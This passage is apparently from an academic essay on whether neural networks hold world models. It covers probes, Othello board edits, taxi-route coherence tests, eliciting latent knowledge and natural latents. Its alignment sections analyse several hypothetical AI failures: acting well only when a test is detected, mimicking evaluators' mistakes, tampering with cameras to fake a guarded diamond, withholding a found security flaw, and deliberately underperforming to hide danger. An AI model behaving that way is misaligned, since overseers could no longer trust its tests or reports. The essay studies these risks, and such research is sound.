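| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the second probe could have done nearly as well by memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first.

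*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain information about random labels. Its own probe reached 74% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little to this result. The objection is correct, because the labels depend only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its label. A control task therefore measures how much a probe can achieve by one particular shortcut, not how much it can achieve without information from the network, so researchers have to choose a control that matches the shortcut they are worried about.

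*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given internal state would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

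A probe can also detect the wrong variable. Yetman reports an experiment in which Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well on the original sentences, but some did worse than chance on negated versions. They had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. No control task with random labels would have revealed this.

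### A network that learned Othello

The best-known attempt to go beyond probes used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to continue lists of moves such as "E6". They gave it no rules or information about the board.

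After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games that began with that move, so it can't simply have memorised games.

They probed each layer for the contents of every square (black, white or empty). The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

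| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important comparison because even random processing preserves some information about the moves. Training the network barely improves the linear probe's accuracy but greatly improves the nonlinear probe's. This suggests that the trained network computes the state of the board, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

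To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations directly. Suppose the moves so far have left a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output was a black disc there. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because after a single edit the next layer restored the white disc. Then they had the network predict the next move. If the network uses its representation of the board, it should predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

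They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that could never arise in a legal game.

The edit changes the network's predictions to ones that would suit a different board, which is the kind of evidence that was missing for the frog. It also shows which internal activity represents black and which represents white. If somebody reversed the probe's labels, so that it reported black discs as white, the mutual information would be the same, but edits guided by the probe would produce predictions for the wrong board.

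### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier probes had tested for the wrong variable. The network represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified about 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for a linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty".

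The two codes carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. A linear probe can't combine the two in this way, just as a neuron that adds up its inputs can't detect a cat that is present when exactly one of two other neurons fires.

Editing became much simpler with the right variable. For each change they wanted to make to a square, such as turning "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

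However, the network doesn't always need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes predicted the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. It may use a shortcut late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the board representation in the second half of games still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network seems to combine several methods.

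In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, on Othello. They report recovering the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features. This makes it less likely that the board representation is a peculiarity of one network or one probe.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

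Othello is a favourable case, but a network can also predict very well without tracking the state of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but nearly all its moves are legal because columns are seldom full.

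Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two stricter tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether it identifies the continuations that are possible in one state but not in another.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each set of directions began with the start and the destination. Some journeys took the shortest path, some took the shortest path on a map with altered distances, and some followed a random route. In the last column, an adversary replaced 10% of the model's turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

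| Trained on | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models passed the usual tests for representing the city, but the first two failed almost completely when they had to re-route. Even the third model was inconsistent. A probe could find the taxi's location in it 99% of the time, but for half of the states the model allowed different continuations depending on how the taxi had got there.

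Vafa and colleagues tested whether a few slips could make a nearly perfect model look incoherent. They took journeys from the true map, introduced errors at the random-walk model's own rate, and reconstructed a street map from the result. This map was much closer to Manhattan than the one they reconstructed from the model's journeys, which needed impossible streets and flyovers. Apparent incoherence is easier to excuse in the model trained on altered distances, because a driver's earlier turns are evidence of which distances apply, and so of where the driver will go next. This excuse doesn't apply to the random-walk model, because a random walker's past turns are almost no help in predicting the next one.

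The network trained on random Othello games passed both tests, while the one trained on expert games failed them. Nanda and colleagues edited the network trained on random games, so the strongest evidence that a network represents the board comes from one that also behaves coherently. Vafa and colleagues found low compression scores, from 0.08 to 0.53, in eight large language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

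### What a network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each state of a game an arbitrary label, trained a network further on a few labelled examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. A network that has organised what it learned around the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and often different labels to games that don't.

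An Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same, and these boards tended to have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained another kind of network to output the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

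This result may be compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of the linear probes, despite the apparent conflict. The probes show what information the network has available while it predicts moves, while the new test shows which features it uses when it learns something else. A network could compute the whole board in its middle layers and still learn new tasks most easily by using the list of legal moves.

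In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One, for example, included the cosine of a cosine of one mass.

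*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it first had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead, the result depended on how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the share of variation that the best linear probe explained.

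| Positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network had learned a Newtonian model, which calculates forces, and the second a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues the curve. The Keplerian network predicted better. Vafa and colleagues' transformer may therefore have had a different model of the planets from the one they were looking for.

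The probes alone don't establish this. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the force to see whether the planet's predicted path changed to match, and a probe score of 0.9 for the "wrong" quantity shows that a network can easily carry information it may not use. Their distinction still matters for what counts as a world model. Both networks predict how an undisturbed planet moves. But if a passing star knocked the planet off course, a network that fitted one ellipse to all 100 positions would presumably mispredict its path, while one that worked from the last two could recover at once.

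### Criteria for networks

Philosophers have used such experiments to say when a network's state is a representation. Yetman reports that Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criteria are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the system uses this information to perform a task, and that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Probes test the first two conditions, and interventions test the last two. The board state in the Othello network meets all four. Yetman thinks some states in large language models do as well, citing work by Anthropic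 on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified a pattern of activations associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original strength, the model brought up the bridge unprompted and identified itself as the bridge.

The bridge experiment is weaker evidence than the Othello one. It shows that the pattern influences whether the model talks about the bridge, so the pattern is related to the bridge, but it doesn't identify anything the pattern represents as true. In the Othello experiment, changing E6 from "yours" to "mine" produces a representation with a definite condition for being correct, and the network's predictions change to match it.

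Harding ties each representation to a particular task, and Yetman objects that this loses generality. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two places in the city, not just one particular pair. The taxi models support Yetman's objection, because a state that guides a model only along its usual routes is a worse candidate for a map than one that also guides it on detours.

Belief requires more than representation. Yetman reports that Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state in a language model to carry information about truth and to meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The LLaMA probes show why accuracy isn't enough. A state that marked both a sentence and its negation as true would presumably fail the coherence condition, and one that worked for sentences about cities but not about chemistry would fail the uniformity condition.

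### Can a flexible mapping match anything?

Researchers who intervene on a network need a rule for translating between its activations and what they supposedly represent. Those who use causal abstraction make this rule explicit by pairing each variable in a simple algorithm with some part of the network. They then check whether changing that part has the effect that changing the variable would have in the algorithm. This test becomes too easy to pass if the rule can be as complicated as they like.

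Suppose a layer of the Othello network stored only the list of moves. A sufficiently powerful translator could compute the board from the list. To turn E6 black, it could replace the list with one from another game that leads to the same board except for a black disc on E6. The network would then predict the right moves for the edited board. The experiment would succeed even though the layer contained no board, because the translator would have computed the board and found the replacement list itself.

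Two features of the Othello experiments count against this explanation. Li and colleagues' second set of boards can't arise in any legal game, so the translator would have no legal list of moves to substitute. Nanda and colleagues' translation adds the same numbers for a given change to a square regardless of the rest of the game, so it is too simple to work out a board. The best reply to the triviality problem is therefore to limit the translation before running the experiment, much as researchers use control tasks to favour simple probes.

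The limit can cause us to miss representations, because a network might use a more complicated code. Nanda and colleagues raise a related difficulty about a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. They suggest that the choice may depend on the observer. But if later layers use the neuron's activity directly to calculate gravity, which depends on the squared distance, that is a reason to call it a representation of distance squared.

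Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can also be circular. The experimenter has to supply a model of the world, such as an Othello board, before looking for it in the network, so finding it isn't surprising. The reply is that choosing what to look for doesn't determine the result. Researchers expected the network to represent pieces as black and white, but the linear probe for those colours did badly. They also didn't expect the network to find legal moves before it had finished working out the state of the board. The danger is greater when a search fails, because the network may have a different model that nobody has thought to look for.

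An intervention may also fail because the network stores the same information in two places. Removing one copy may then change nothing, even though the network normally uses both. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". One pattern of activations may also represent two variables, so that an edit meant for one changes the other. Harding proposes checking, after the edit, that probes for the second variable still give the same answers as before.

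### Telling the network's mistakes from the probe's

Suppose the moves have left a white disc on E6, but a probe reads it as black. Either the network represents the board incorrectly or the probe has misread the network, and the network's predictions can often show which. If they fit a board with a black disc on E6, the network has misrepresented the square, but if they fit the true board, the probe is wrong. Li and colleagues deliberately produced the first result with their edits, which made the network predict moves for a board that conflicted with the game it had received.

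Yetman doesn't think a theory of representation needs a separate criterion for misrepresentation. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and someone whose map is wrong about everything except the motorways will do well if they stay on the motorways. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure. This shows that we also need to know how a system uses its representations, but not that a state could represent without being able to be wrong. Without a requirement that representations can be wrong, the four conditions seem to count the Watt governor as representing, and they leave open what it would mean for its arms to misrepresent something.

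### What training selects for

On theories that base content on function, a state in a network can be false only if it has a function. Nobody designed the Othello network's board state, so its function would have to come from training. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next move and adjusts every connection slightly to make that move more probable. The board state exists because it improved predictions, much as the rat presses the lever because doing so brought food.

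Shea's account allows learning to confer functions in this way. Each change to the network depends on how slightly different connections would have performed, so the procedure favours some variants over others, even though it never builds the rejected ones. This answers somebody who thinks functions require selection among variants and might object that there is only one network, which changes gradually.

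The function is harder to identify. Training rewards a language model only for predicting text, but its states may still represent more than facts about text, because a state can contribute to a general goal by tracking something more specific. The networks that grouped together boards with the same legal moves seem to support the narrower view, that the states represent only such facts as which word is likely to come next. However, natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, and we don't conclude that a beaver's tail slap represents the beaver's future offspring. Similarly, the Othello network predicts legal moves by tracking the discs, and the discs explain why its predictions succeed.

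Yetman leaves open whether language models represent text or the world. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so the text can't be wrong about the world as ordinary writing can. If most texts repeat a popular myth, a model that repeats it will predict text better than one that corrects it. The internal state that leads the model to repeat the myth will then have done what training favoured, and it will have succeeded because people believe the myth, not because the myth is true. On a consumer-based theory, this is a reason to say that the state correctly represents what people write rather than misrepresents the world.

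Developers now also train models on tasks where success isn't measured by how well the model predicts text. When they reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, training favors states that track what the program will really do over states that track what programmers usually say about such programs. When they reward answers that human raters like, training favors states that track what raters believe. The same model may therefore contain states with different kinds of function. To distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks common opinion, researchers need sentences on which truth and common opinion differ, because on most sentences a probe would give the same reading for both states.

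## Which notion of world model alignment arguments need

A state might track common opinion instead of the truth. Whether that matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the claim that an AI has a world model. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, rely on such claims in at least five arguments, and these require very different things of the model.

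### What competence implies

The simplest argument is that an agent that does well at long and varied tasks must have a world model, so it must know how its surroundings work, including parts that its developers understand less well than it does. The argument is valid if "know" means only that the agent's policy carries the information. Richens and colleagues proved the premise for agents that are competent at enough goals in a finite, unchanging environment.

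Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, so nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks in a domain too unpredictable to model.

People who worry about AI usually want the stronger conclusion that the agent could use its knowledge for goals nobody trained it for. Richens and colleagues point out that competence at a small set of simple goals fixes the transition probabilities, and that these are enough in principle to work out a good policy for any goal. A robot that has learned only to match lamps to doors would then have the facts it needs to plan a way out of the building.

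But the stronger conclusion requires a predictor that the agent itself can use to plan when its goal changes, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent has one. A lookup table of lamp choices determines the same probabilities, but it has no row for leaving the building. The taxi models produced legal turns on their usual routes but mostly failed on detours, which is a reason not to assume that every successful network has such a predictor.

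### Behaving well because someone is checking

An AI might behave well in tests because it has a model of its overseers rather than because it has the goals they wanted. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

One version of this argument needs hardly any model. Suppose every test reaches the AI in the same file format, and the AI behaves well only when it detects that format. A single state that correlates with being tested and controls the AI's choices is enough to make the tests misleading. Developers could fix this by changing the format. Another version requires the AI to have a predictor of its overseers' responses and use it to choose its actions. This would be harder to fix, because an AI that predicted which actions its overseers would notice could pass tests it had never encountered.

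*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for systems that answer questions. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect, but always misses a certain bug, which occurs in 50 of them. An AI that reports the truth agrees with the engineer 950 times. An AI that predicts the engineer's verdict agrees 1,000 times, so training favours it. Friedl and colleagues call this second kind of AI an evaluation simulator. They call an agent "robustly capable" if its policy earns the highest expected reward under every change to the environment, and they prove that every such agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict. Random slips by the engineer needn't have this effect, because the AI can't predict them.

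This shows that an optimal answerer's behaviour must track the evaluator's opinion, but not that anything inside the answerer represents the evaluator. The AI might have learned that code with a certain pattern gets the label "correct" without having a model of an engineer. An AI with such a model and one without it could behave differently if somebody told them that the engineer had learned to spot the bug. A robustly capable agent would by definition adapt, but a real network might not. The theorem also covers only a single decision that affects nothing except the reward, so it doesn't apply to an AI that influences its overseers.

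An experiment like the edits to the Othello network could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would look for a state that seems to indicate that someone is checking, switch it off during a test, and see whether the AI acts as it does when nobody checks. If it did, the argument would hold whichever theory of content is correct, because it concerns only what the state predicts and causes.

### The vault and its reporter

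*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

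People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two different reporters do equally well on those. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's model of the situation. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country", the direct translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and converts them to one of those terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

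| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering | An obvious fake image | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after expert tampering | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only the first three cases, both reporters get perfect scores. If people have mislabelled some cases, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues argue more generally that if the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong somewhere outside it, a training method that doesn't distinguish between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

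One response is to reward answers that vary even when the footage stays the same, because the direct translator's answers vary with hidden facts and the human simulator's do not. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible given the footage. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state without revealing what the predictor has inferred about the diamond.

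What the predictor must contain depends on what "knows" means. If it means carrying information, the argument about predicting the footage is persuasive, at least for tampering that affects what the camera shows. But an honest report also requires a state that is about the diamond rather than its picture. In ordinary cases the diamond and its picture occur together, like the flies and the small dark specks in Fodor's pond, so a probe trained on those cases could find a state about either one.

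Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. They assume that this model has the same variables as the real environment and that each question refers to exactly one of them. They acknowledge that without these assumptions, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. They therefore take states with determinate content as given and don't explain how a network could come to have them. The best evidence that a network can have such states still comes from the edits to the Othello network, and the failure of the LLaMA truth probes shows that this is much less certain for language models.

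### Aiming an AI at something real

Suppose developers find a state inside an AI that seems to stand for the diamond, and make the AI search for plans that keep the diamond safe according to that state. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes a general version of this approach, in which developers look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's search towards that target. This works only if the concept still refers to the same thing once the AI is optimising for it.

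This is a much harder condition than the frog's concept of a fly has to meet. Pellets are rare in a frog's pond, so it hardly matters whether the frog's state represents flies or small dark specks. An AI that searches through thousands of plans will find ways to fake a diamond's image, which may be easier than guarding the diamond. If it is indeterminate whether the AI's state represents the diamond or its image, that state gives no assurance about which one the AI will protect.

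Wentworth also argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to say what the target is. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet. Their values therefore depend on latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. But some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Somebody might care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, while an AI's more accurate world model would contain no ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model instead, it inherits the person's mistakes. The pointers problem is to determine what in the world, if anything, a model's variables correspond to, and what that correspondence consists in.

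Learning from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low rankings to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but don't notice the killings in worlds where the news omits them. The AI could conclude that people prefer killings to go unreported. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because people choose based on what they believe about each world, not what is true of it.

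One hope is that the world limits which concepts are useful. Natural abstractions are concepts that fit the world so well that very different minds would arrive at them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem in *Natural Latents* about when one mind's variable must be available in another's model.

Suppose Alice and Bob each model two photographs of the same bicycle, taken on different days. The bicycle is red or blue, and each photograph shows sunshine or rain independently of the other. Alice's variable is the bicycle's colour, which meets two conditions:

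1. Mediation: once you know the colour, the first photograph reveals nothing more about the second.
2. Redundancy: either photograph alone is enough to determine the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Suppose that Bob makes the same predictions as Alice about the photographs, and that his variable also accounts for everything the photographs have in common. Even if Bob's variable is an odd one, such as the colour combined with the first day's weather, Alice's variable is a function of it, because any variable that accounts for what the photographs share has to include the colour. Alice would have no such guarantee if she used Bob's odd variable, since somebody who used the colour alone couldn't recover the weather from it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee.

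The theorem also has an approximate form. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Seeing one batch makes it almost certain whether heads were in the majority in the other, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

This goes further than mutual information. Two natural latents over the same observations may have opposite labels, but Alice and Bob can find the right translation by looking at a photograph together, because each photograph determines both variables. It doesn't give a theory of reference, because Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into observations and, according to Wentworth and Lorell, would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

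The vault example shows how much depends on that division. Each of two successive stretches of footage determines whether the camera shows a diamond, so that fact is a natural latent over the footage, but whether the vault contains a diamond is not, because the footage no longer determines it after expert tampering. One would have to choose observations that still determine whether the diamond is there after tampering, and the theorem doesn't specify which observations those are.

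It is also unclear how many of the concepts people care about are natural. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises work on natural latents for returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. One of its commenters suggests honesty as a test. A person who sets a poisoned ant trap deceives the ants, but few would call that person dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. A far more capable AI might see people the same way. Another commenter doubts that even "chair" is natural, since what chairs have in common is that one person can sit on them. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours.

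Both these objections and the hope they answer are speculative. *The Plan − 2025 Update* itself says that natural latents specify what information a system has to pass around, but much less about how the system will represent it. Sam Eisenstat has developed a related theory of how to choose latent variables, which *Condensation* compares with Wentworth's work. For now, neither theory can show that a particular state in a network will keep referring to diamonds when an AI has a reason to fake them.

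### Verifying plans with an extracted model

Some AI safety proposals would check an AI's plans against an explicit model of the world before anyone carried them out. Richens and colleagues note that an AI without such a model may become capable faster than people can build one. They suggest extracting the model from the AI's behaviour, which should give a more accurate model as the AI gets better at long tasks.

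This argument requires only an accurate predictor. It doesn't depend on whether the AI consults the model, or whether any of the model's states can be false, because the people who check the plan supply the meanings of the variables. If the extracted model gives a plan a 30% chance of flooding the building, that is reason enough to reject the plan.

The extracted model has to be highly accurate, however. If it leaves out a one-in-a-thousand accident, a plan that runs this risk 1,000 times will look safe, though the chance of at least one accident is 63%. Richens and colleagues' bound guarantees an error no larger than the event's probability P only when the goals have a depth of about 2/P or more, even if the agent is optimal. That depth is about 2,000 for a one-in-a-thousand event and 2 million for a one-in-a-million event.

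Extracting the model also depends, less obviously, on the AI's goodwill. An AI that recognised the goals used for extraction could deliberately choose badly to hide that an action is dangerous. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes the agent is competent at these goals, but nobody could confirm that assumption without already knowing the probabilities. Verification is therefore safest with an AI that lacks the kind of model of its overseers described above.

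The five arguments compare as follows.

| Argument | Weakest notion that makes it valid | Do current results supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence implies knowledge | A policy that fixes the transition probabilities | Yes, for competent agents in simple environments |
| The agent could use this knowledge for new goals | A predictor that the agent can consult for any goal | Not from behaviour alone |
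| The AI behaves well because of a cue that someone is checking | A state that correlates with checking and controls choice | No general proof, but experiments could test for it |
| The AI behaves well because it models its overseers | A predictor of their responses that guides choice | Partly, for optimal agents that answer questions |
| An AI can report honestly what it knows | States with content determinate enough to separate the facts from how they appear | In a board game, but not in general |
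| Developers can aim an AI at things through its own concepts | Content that stays the same while the AI optimises for it | No, though natural latents are a start |
| People can verify plans with an extracted model | An accurate predictor in terms that people understand | In small environments, if the AI cooperates |

### Whether risk depends on content

If predictors and behaviour are enough for several of these arguments, we might hope to do without content altogether. An AI harms people through what it does, and we can describe that without deciding what its states represent. Richens and colleagues' paper fits this view well because it draws conclusions about abilities and safety from behaviour alone, although they don't propose the view themselves.

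The view can even cover much of what people want from latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues stress that their questions are about objective facts about the world, not whether the AI is lying. The ordinary meaning of "the diamond is on the pedestal" already determines when the sentence is true. We could therefore ask for a reporter that answers truthfully whenever the predictor's states contain enough information to determine the answer. This requirement excludes the human simulator without assigning any content to the predictor.

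Friedl and colleagues separate this goal from honesty. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the agent thinks most likely. Their example is a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. If he ignores the linesmen's correct reports and makes the wrong call, he is honest but not truthful. They prove that the honest and truthful policies are the same for sufficiently capable agents whose observations settle the question, so in those cases asking for truth would be enough.

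Suppose two AIs each review a program and call it safe, though it has a flaw. One missed the flaw, while the other found it and didn't report it. Their review records are identical, but only the second could use the flaw to break into the system. More training at finding flaws would help with the first AI but might make the second more dangerous. To choose the right remedy, developers need to know whether the AI had a state that represented the flaw.

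The two AIs would act differently if they had a chance to exploit the flaw, so someone who wants to drop the notion of content can reply that their behaviour differs after all. But nobody can test an AI in every situation that might matter. The claim that the second AI has represented the flaw lets us predict how it will act across many untested situations. That claim could be wrong, for example if the state affects what the AI says about the program but never what it does. So content is useful even to somebody who cares only about behaviour, much as the toy device's count explains where it will stop after any number of slips.

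Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, objects that if a message means whatever it makes more probable, we can't properly define lying, much as Skyrms's measure left no room for false signals. If an AI says "the diamond is safe" only when the diamond is gone, an observer who knows the pattern will infer that it is gone, and on this account that is all the message means. Demski instead holds that we see meaning in something when we endorse it as a guide to what is true, and that we endorse a process when we would adopt its conclusions if we knew them. The AI's sentence fails this test, although it carries all the information about the diamond.

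Wentworth wants something similar for whole systems. In an interview on AXRP episode 15, he gives the example of *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards sugar by tracking whether the concentration is rising. Biologists say that it keeps a model of its surroundings, but their equations describe only how the amounts of chemicals change. He would like a way to recover "something that is semantically its world model" from such equations.

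In more recent work on honesty, Friedl and colleagues agree with Demski that beliefs are needed, but do not adopt Demski's view of what they are. They define honesty by the agent's beliefs and stay neutral between theories that treat a belief as an internal representation and theories that treat it as a pattern of behaviour. This neutrality is reasonable in a definition but harder to maintain in an experiment, because researchers who want to reward honesty directly have to decide which internal state or behaviour counts as the belief.

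The case for dropping content is strongest when people can check the outcomes themselves, or can extract a predictor and check plans with it. It is weakest when developers want to give an AI a goal. A goal like "protect the diamond" has to apply to situations that nobody has listed, so a record of past behaviour can't replace it. But even a goal doesn't need perfectly determinate content. If the AI's state were indeterminate between "diamond" and "hard, clear crystal of carbon", this would be harmless, because a plan that protects one protects the other. Developers only need to rule out readings that a plan could satisfy while the diamond disappears.

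### What thermodynamics would have to add

Thermodynamic arguments might help with directing an AI's goals at particular things in the world, because efficiency influences what a memory holds. Suppose a signal's next value depends only on its present one. A memory with no nonpredictive information can then hold information only about facts that the present and next values each determine with certainty, such as the direction of a field that never reverses. This requirement is the redundancy condition for natural latents. One might therefore expect efficient systems that need a memory to favour natural concepts.

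This pressure is negligible for present AI systems. A chip uses about the same energy to multiply by the weights of a good model as by those of a bad one, and far more than the thermodynamic minimum. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a more plausible source of pressure in the limited capacity of a system to pass information between its parts, which will often lead it to represent natural latents. This pressure comes from the network's design and training rather than from heat. To show that thermodynamics matters here, someone would have to show that what a network represents affects how much energy it uses, and that training favours representations that use less. They would also have to show that the network uses the memory, and that the memory is about the things people want it to be about.

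Thermodynamics is more useful as a theory of the environment. In a box of gas, collisions magnify any uncertainty about the molecules until the only useful facts left are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. *The Plan − 2025 Update* points out that this is true for any observer, whether a person, an alien or a superintelligence. The gas is the clearest example so far of physics determining which variables a predictor should use. A similar argument about diamonds would have to show which facts about a vault persist and leave traces in many places, even after somebody has tampered with the camera.
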